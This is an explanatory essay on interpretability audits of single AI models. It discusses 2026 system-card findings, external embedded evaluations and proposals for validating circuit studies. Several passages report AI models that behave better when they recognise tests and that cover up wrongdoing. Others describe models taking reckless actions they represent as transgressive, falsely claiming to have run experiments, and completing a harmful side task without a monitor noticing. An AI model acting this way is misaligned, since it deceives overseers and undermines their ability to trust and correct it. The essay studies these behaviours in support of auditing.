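Suppose *p*, the probability before the audit that the model is dangerous, is 10 per cent. A clean result lowers the probability only to 7.7 per cent if the audit detects a quarter of dangerous models, but to 1.1 per cent if it detects nine in ten.

Auditors have to estimate *d* from model organisms made in many different ways. They cannot measure *d* on the model they are auditing because they do not know whether that model is dangerous.

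### Internals in the release assessments of 2026

Anthropic has begun to use such methods before releasing models, and describes the results in system cards, the reports it publishes with each model. For Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with attribution graphs and activation oracles, but a simpler experiment had the clearest effect on the assessment.

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and reran its behavioural tests. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, while most other results changed little.

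Anthropic took this as some evidence that Opus 4.6 might assist with misuse more often in real use than in tests. It also offered a less worrying explanation, that the model might recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and would do so in real use too. Mowshowitz thought it should not be difficult to find out which explanation was right.

Later assessments looked more closely at bad behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic examined which internal representations in Claude Mythos Preview contributed to destructive actions, and studied two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists features such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals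 represented these actions as transgressive at the time. This makes it less likely that the model had misunderstood the rules.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes a more automated approach. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activation, but some statements in them may still be false.

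Anthropic gave this tool to an investigator based on Claude, which looked for places where the model's internals differed from what it wrote. The investigator mostly read transcripts that had already raised concerns. Claude grouped the findings into patterns of behaviour, and people reviewed the groups. Ten of the patterns appear in the card. For example, in some transcripts the model seemed to have chosen a harmful action before it wrote its reasoning about whether to take it. In others, it represented the user as having approved an action the user had never requested.

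In a coding session, the model wrote that one of its game strategies won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. A tool that describes the model's activations indicated that it was inventing an experiment. The claim was clearly false even without looking inside the model, but the tool added evidence that the model represented the claim as false, which points to dishonesty rather than confusion.

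The second example is harder to verify. The model talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it, and handled the conversation well. Nobody mentioned a test, but descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly referred to grading, with phrases like "reward-model scoring example". The only supporting evidence in the transcript came much later, when the model briefly considered whether the situation was a role play or a consistency test. If the descriptions are right, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real user.

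Anthropic said that earlier models had shown similar patterns, and it did not consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment. It released the model, though it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. The findings from the activations helped Anthropic judge how far to trust its behavioural tests but do not appear to have affected the overall risk rating.

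Most of the selected transcripts had already raised concerns, so the analysis cannot show how often the patterns occur in ordinary use or find a problem that does not show in behaviour. Using Claude to investigate Claude is also a risk, because the investigator may share the blind spots of the model it is studying. Anthropic found a slight bias of this kind in Mythos 5.1, which graded bad behaviour 0.1 points more leniently on a ten-point scale when told that Claude was responsible.

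Mythos 5.1 also illustrates why auditors want to look at a model's internals. In tests that asked it to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, it did about as well with its written reasoning switched off as with it set to maximum. Even at maximum, it wrote very little reasoning for an auditor to read.

### Which model the audit covers

An audit of "one model" can cover several networks or only part of the system that people use. All the activations in Anthropic's September analysis came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Further training before release could have strengthened, weakened or removed the patterns in those activations. Generalizing from the snapshot to the released model is a smaller step than generalizing to another company's model, but it still requires evidence.

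A released product includes safeguards as well as weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same network with different safeguards. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, they can switch the conversation to an older Claude model. Anthropic tested this arrangement and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, because the older model was less well aligned. Even a complete explanation of Fable 5.1's circuits would not cover the model that responds in some of the riskiest conversations.

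Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* accordingly assesses companies rather than individual models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, received access to the participating companies' most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

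### Who can check the findings

Because Claude is a closed model, outside researchers cannot repeat Anthropic's analyses, or check whether a different tool would have found something Anthropic missed, without the company's help. They can build attribution graphs of open models such as Llama, but this tests the method and not the findings about Claude.

METR's past assessments, listed in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, show the same divide. METR assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, but it assessed OpenAI and Anthropic models in partnership with those companies. Without a partnership, outsiders often have to study companies' reports instead of their models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compares how transparent and verifiable different companies' system cards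 are, but does not evaluate the models.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Their staff work in a secure environment at OpenAI, within an agreed scope. They can publish their conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

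Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them or their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score in training by unintended means).

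OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed much more restrictive. Apollo Research and Transluce also plan to study mainly what the models do and whether OpenAI would notice. Neither has announced a plan to repeat a detailed circuit study.

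Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. This is valuable because readers can learn little from a report that finds no problems unless they know where the assessors were allowed to look.

### New models every few weeks

A case study can take months, and a developer may replace the model before the researchers finish. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Three weeks later it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model that matched or beat both on many tests. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced upgrades to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on November 9. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Olah and colleagues hoped in 2020 that important models might stop changing every year, but that now looks very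 optimistic.

Better tools can reduce the delay. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when their method works, an experienced researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours. Testing the interpretation takes longer. Researchers also have to train a replacement model first, and because it imitates one network, they have to train another for each new model they study.

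Some findings may carry over from one version to the next. Anthropic used the same automated approach on Opus 5 and then on Mythos 5.1, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers another analysis of internals in the card for the November models. If a pattern appears in each release, auditors know where to look in the next one. However, a repeated pattern is weak evidence about other developers' models, and it could partly reflect the tool. An autoencoder that tends to describe ordinary conversations as graded exercises would do so for every model.

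The need to audit quickly is therefore a better argument against slow, manual methods than against studying one model closely. A manual study of a retired model can still reveal kinds of problems to look for in its successors, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release that model.

### Whether safety needs a detailed mechanism

Some critics have a more basic objection, that detailed mechanisms are the wrong thing to look for. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that most proposed ways for interpretability to improve safety were unconvincing. Segerie thought that auditing models for deception was out of reach and that other methods could do much of what people wanted from interpretability.

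Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science. Before anyone understood electricity, nobody could have described most of its uses, and understanding how AI systems think might also have benefits that are hard to imagine in advance. This is a reasonable defence of basic research, but it does not help a company that must decide next month whether to release a model.

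Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a broader case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They were responding partly to an essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that researchers would develop something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They also argue that a model whose weights fill terabytes probably has no accurate explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A shorter explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

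Their other argument is based on the field's record. They point to the BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, and to the months-long study of Chinchilla, which found components that worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. They also cite Google DeepMind's March 2025 decision to give less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

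The argument about length is a convincing objection to summarising a whole model, but auditors often have narrower questions that can have short answers, such as whether the model registered that it had made up an experiment. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer when auditors want to show that a model is safe, because they would have to rule out dangers in situations they have not thought of. The BERT and Chinchilla examples are a reason to test explanations on more varied prompts rather than give up on them.

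Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control a model's behaviour, an approach called representation engineering. Anthropic's suppression of evaluation awareness resembles this approach in that it changed the model's behaviour without first explaining the circuit behind it.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that explaining an AI system piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this wider understanding. They think mechanistic interpretability can provide it if researchers coordinate different methods, as biologists do. On their view, a study of one circuit is useful as part of an account of the whole model.

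Neel Nanda has moved closer to the critics while continuing to work on model internals. His team at Google DeepMind proposed that researchers stop treating complete reverse engineering as the goal and choose methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks related to safety. A result from Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this approach. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations, its score on a test of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to 8 per cent. They learned that the original score was too low without having to identify a circuit.

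The weakness of this approach is that a task can stop reflecting the safety problem it stands for without anyone noticing. Simple methods can also fail on unfamiliar data. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* reports a small test of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on Google's Gemma 2. The probe did no better than chance on data unlike its training data, while predictions based on the model's behaviour remained accurate. The paper proposes judging every method by what it can predict, with transfer to other models as the hardest test.

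Tools that scan each new release need evidence from many models, since auditors rarely have time to validate them afresh. When a tool finds something ambiguous, auditors need to analyse that particular model more deeply. Suppressing representations of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 made it more willing to assist with misuse, either because the model had been behaving better when it recognised a test or because the experiment had damaged its ability to recognise misuse. Only the first explanation would be a reason to distrust the safety tests. To tell which is right, researchers would have to find out what those representations do in Opus 4.6 when it receives a realistic request, which a study of five other models could not show.

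## Proposals for judging single-model studies

Reviewers who stop asking for more models by default still need a way to decide what a paper lacks. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 offer one, and authors can run most of the recommended tests on the model they already studied.

### Reviewing that continues after publication

Researchers go on finding problems with papers after peer review ends, and they discuss them in forum comments, Discord servers and private messages. Lan and colleagues want to collect these discussions on a shared platform. In one of their examples, a researcher commenting on LessWrong retested the names circuit in GPT-2 small with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right and checks whether the behaviour survives. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, and the researcher was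 unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who reads only the published paper will not learn about this result.

On the platform, researchers could post replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, or comment on a single graph without reviewing the whole paper. They could also propose guidelines, debate them with evidence and revise them at any time. Lan and colleagues call this continuous reviewing and intend it to supplement peer review.

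The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. For example, when Miller and colleagues showed that the circuit's 87 per cent faithfulness score depends on the method of ablation, anyone who had registered a claim that relied on the score would have received a warning.

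Lan and colleagues list common pitfalls with a check for each. Earlier research provides real cases of several:

| Pitfall | Check | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation fails on broader data | Test unusual inputs and data held back from the analysis | A BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset |
| The authors show only favourable examples | Use random or complete samples and report failures | Circuits that match the model on average but not on many single sentences |
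| The method finds patterns in anything | Run it on random models or scrambled labels | Random directions in BERT that seemed meaningful |
| Other pathways compensate for an ablation | Try several ablations and kinds of intervention | Backup name movers |
| The result depends on the prompts | Vary templates, datasets and seeds | Sentences that repeat "Mary" as well as "John" |

They warn against treating such guidelines as a definitive checklist, since passing one can give a false sense of rigour. In their demonstration, they asked a language model to compare a toy explanation of the names circuit with ten guidelines. The explanation passed eight and failed two, because it reported no tests with different seeds and no alternatives where the search could have removed either of two components. The language model looks for evidence in the text and does not rerun the experiments, so a paper with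 confident but mistaken claims could pass.

The biggest practical objection, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge, is that checking other people's results takes time and brings little prestige. They suggest public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions, but the platform had no active users when they wrote. They answer the objection that interpretability changes too fast for standards by pointing out that general techniques such as activation patching have lasted. This is a fair point about patching, but it applies less well to newer tools such as sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind has already made a lower priority.

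*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the proposal as largely conceptual, although Lan and two coauthors also worked on that survey. It recommends more specific measurements, including one for specificity:

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on all tested behaviours

If removing a circuit damages six tasks equally, the circuit's specificity for each task is 1/6. Li and Subramani found roughly this pattern in five models. The survey also recommends measuring how much of the behaviour a circuit explains, and checking whether the result holds under rewording and new seeds and whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do. None of its five main criteria requires a second architecture, but the survey warns that measuring all of them could be impractical for large studies.

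### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods can find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar result from 2009, when neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

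They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions it should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error:

error of an explanation = average gap between its answers and the model's, over all the questions

The choice of questions matters. Suppose a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. Researchers test three possible circuits, each time setting any component outside the circuit to 0.

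| Test | Full network | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, but force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, but force B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits look perfect on the first two tests, and preferring small circuits would lead researchers to one of the wrong answers. Only the circuit with both components passes the last two tests. In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would separate the candidates. They should then report every explanation that fits equally well.

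The names circuit shows why this would be useful. Wang and colleagues' simpler version was more faithful than their full one, so faithfulness alone would not have been a good reason to present either as the mechanism.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues also want researchers to repeat the whole analysis on randomised networks. If *k* of *B* random networks give a result at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is:

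*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

They tried this on probes of models' activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. Some results do pass the test. For example, the final layers of Pythia-160M represented the locations of places significantly better than random layers did.

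Testing more trained models might not have exposed the problem with the film reviews. If a random network preserves enough information about the words for a probe to succeed, other trained networks probably do too, and successful probes on five of them would look like strong confirmation.

A random network is a less useful baseline for the names circuit because it cannot do the task. Shi and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing the circuit with random circuits inside the trained GPT-2. Many of these checks need no retraining and can reuse saved activations. The proposal exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. This would cover some case studies, but only those that present the mechanism as a hypothesis.

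Two later papers develop parts of this approach. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a way to measure uncertainty when researchers choose their next intervention based on earlier results, as they usually do in a case study. *Position* (2026) asks authors who make causal claims to state the assumptions behind them. Activation patching, for example, can show an effect without showing that the circuit is complete or that no other pathway matters. Its audits found no sections devoted to such assumptions, but the larger one used only abstracts and metadata, which are a poor guide to what a full paper contains. Authors can avoid the requirement by describing what they observed without causal language.

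### Separate verdicts on one circuit

Mechanistic Validity is an online framework from 2026 whose overview names no author or institution. Readers cannot judge it by its creators' record, so they have to check its verdicts against the original papers. It assesses five kinds of validity and deliberately avoids combining them into one score. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the names circuit gives these results:

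| Validity | Question | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is this a distinct, well-defined mechanism? | Partial | The heads' weights fit their roles, but related tasks remain untested |
| Internal | Does the circuit cause the behaviour? | Causally suggestive | It passes tests of necessity and sufficiency, but not under every method |
| External | Does the finding hold in other conditions? | Weak | The effect is large, but evidence from other architectures is missing |
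| Measurement | Are the measurements reliable? | Partial | The circuit beats random components, but its score has no confidence interval |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence support the explanation? | Strong | The account is coherent, although other circuits may fit |

The framework has five overall verdicts, from "proposed" to "validated (within scope)". The names circuit gets the second, "causally suggestive", and comes close to the third, "mechanistically supported". It falls short because of missing tests of specificity, poor control for side effects of ablation, unknown reliability and failure to rule out other circuits. Researchers could work on all four problems using GPT-2 small alone.

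The case study contains errors. It counts later research that weakens the original result while treating cross-model evidence as missing, although Merullo and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium and Tigges and colleagues studied Pythia. It also reports the 87 per cent score as the damage from removing the circuit, but Wang and colleagues measured how well the circuit performed alone. The separate criteria make these mistakes easier to find than a single overall score would, but the verdict needs correcting before a reviewer relies on it.

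A study of one model can earn the highest verdict in the Mechanistic Validity framework. Its *Case Studies* rates the account of modular addition in a one-layer transformer as "validated (within scope)", because the account explains every weight matrix and limits its claim to that network and task. According to *Verdicts*, the next verdict down requires agreement between different methods, plus evidence from either new kinds of prompts or a second model size. *Design Principles* expects most single-model studies to earn one of the two middle verdicts, which the names circuit falls between, and considers both publishable.

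### Dividing depth and breadth between papers

Shared benchmarks can spare authors from having to prove that a method works in general. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits and the variables that models represent. According to Lan and colleagues, everyone uses the same tasks, paired prompts and measures, and the leaderboards use private test sets so that developers cannot tune their methods to them. A good benchmark result supports a team's choice of method, but it cannot show that the team has explained a new circuit correctly.

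Another benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right circuit. A method that succeeds on these transformers may not work on ordinary models, since only the compiled circuits met all of Shi and colleagues' ideal criteria.

In organised replication, one team explains a mechanism and others test how far it extends. Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies in one place. Dotsinski and colleagues' work on competing facts shows what such a project can add, since it tested a new model and also exposed flawed prompts. The drawback is that readers may rely on a broad claim for months or years before anyone tests it.

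Replicators also need a clear description of what to look for, such as the tests that Tigges and colleagues used to identify name movers in Pythia. In *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) observe that researchers have no shared formal way to describe what circuits compute, so many discoveries remain isolated. AI agents may eventually do much of the replication. Bai and colleagues built evaluators that examine a project's code and data as well as its paper, which Lan and colleagues' simple tool cannot do.

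Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a stricter version of the demand for results on other models. Researchers would derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it in advance and test it blind on models they have held back. This prevents them from adjusting their account to fit each new model. They would then carry out interventions and tests on unfamiliar data. The proposal suits a claim about language models in general but would be a strange requirement for an audit of one deployed system.

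### One submission, two claims

Suppose a team studies how OLMo 2 1B closes brackets in short lines of Python code and finds nine attention heads that seem responsible. The abstract could make either of two claims:

- **Narrow:** "In OLMo 2 1B, nine attention heads choose the closing bracket in one-line Python expressions."
- **Broad:** "Language models close brackets with attention heads that find the last unclosed one."

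The proposals would require different evidence for each:

| Proposal | Narrow claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Varied code, random baselines, reported failures and a record of what the claim depends on | The same, plus evidence that other models resemble OLMo |
| Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues | An error estimate with its uncertainty, baselines and every circuit that fits equally well | The same analysis on a sample of models, with a combined estimate |
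| Mechanistic Validity | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity, consistency and reliable measurements | The same, plus tests on other architectures |
| Bugaud | Blind predictions about other models, although the claim does not mention them | Blind predictions about other models |
| Shared benchmarks | Evidence that the search method works | No direct evidence |
| Organised replication | Another team repeats the study on OLMo | Other teams test different models |

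The narrow claim could still be wrong. If removing the nine heads also stops OLMo from closing quotation marks, the team has found something more general than a bracket circuit. If the heads fail on nested brackets, the claim has to exclude nested brackets.

Testing the broad claim on a Gemma model and a Mamba model would be more informative than testing it on three more OLMo models, although Mamba has no attention heads and so could refute the claim as worded even if it tracks brackets in a similar way. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Audit a Claim* counts a finding as "transportable" after a test on either new prompts or new models. A test on new Python expressions would meet that criterion without providing any evidence about Gemma, so the reviewer would also need the framework's separate check that the conclusion names the model, prompts and methods the team tested.

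If the team has only the five days before its first reply to NeurIPS, it could test quotation marks and nested brackets, keep the narrow claim, and present the broad one as a prediction. To make that prediction testable, it would have to say how to recognise the heads in another model and what removing them should break.
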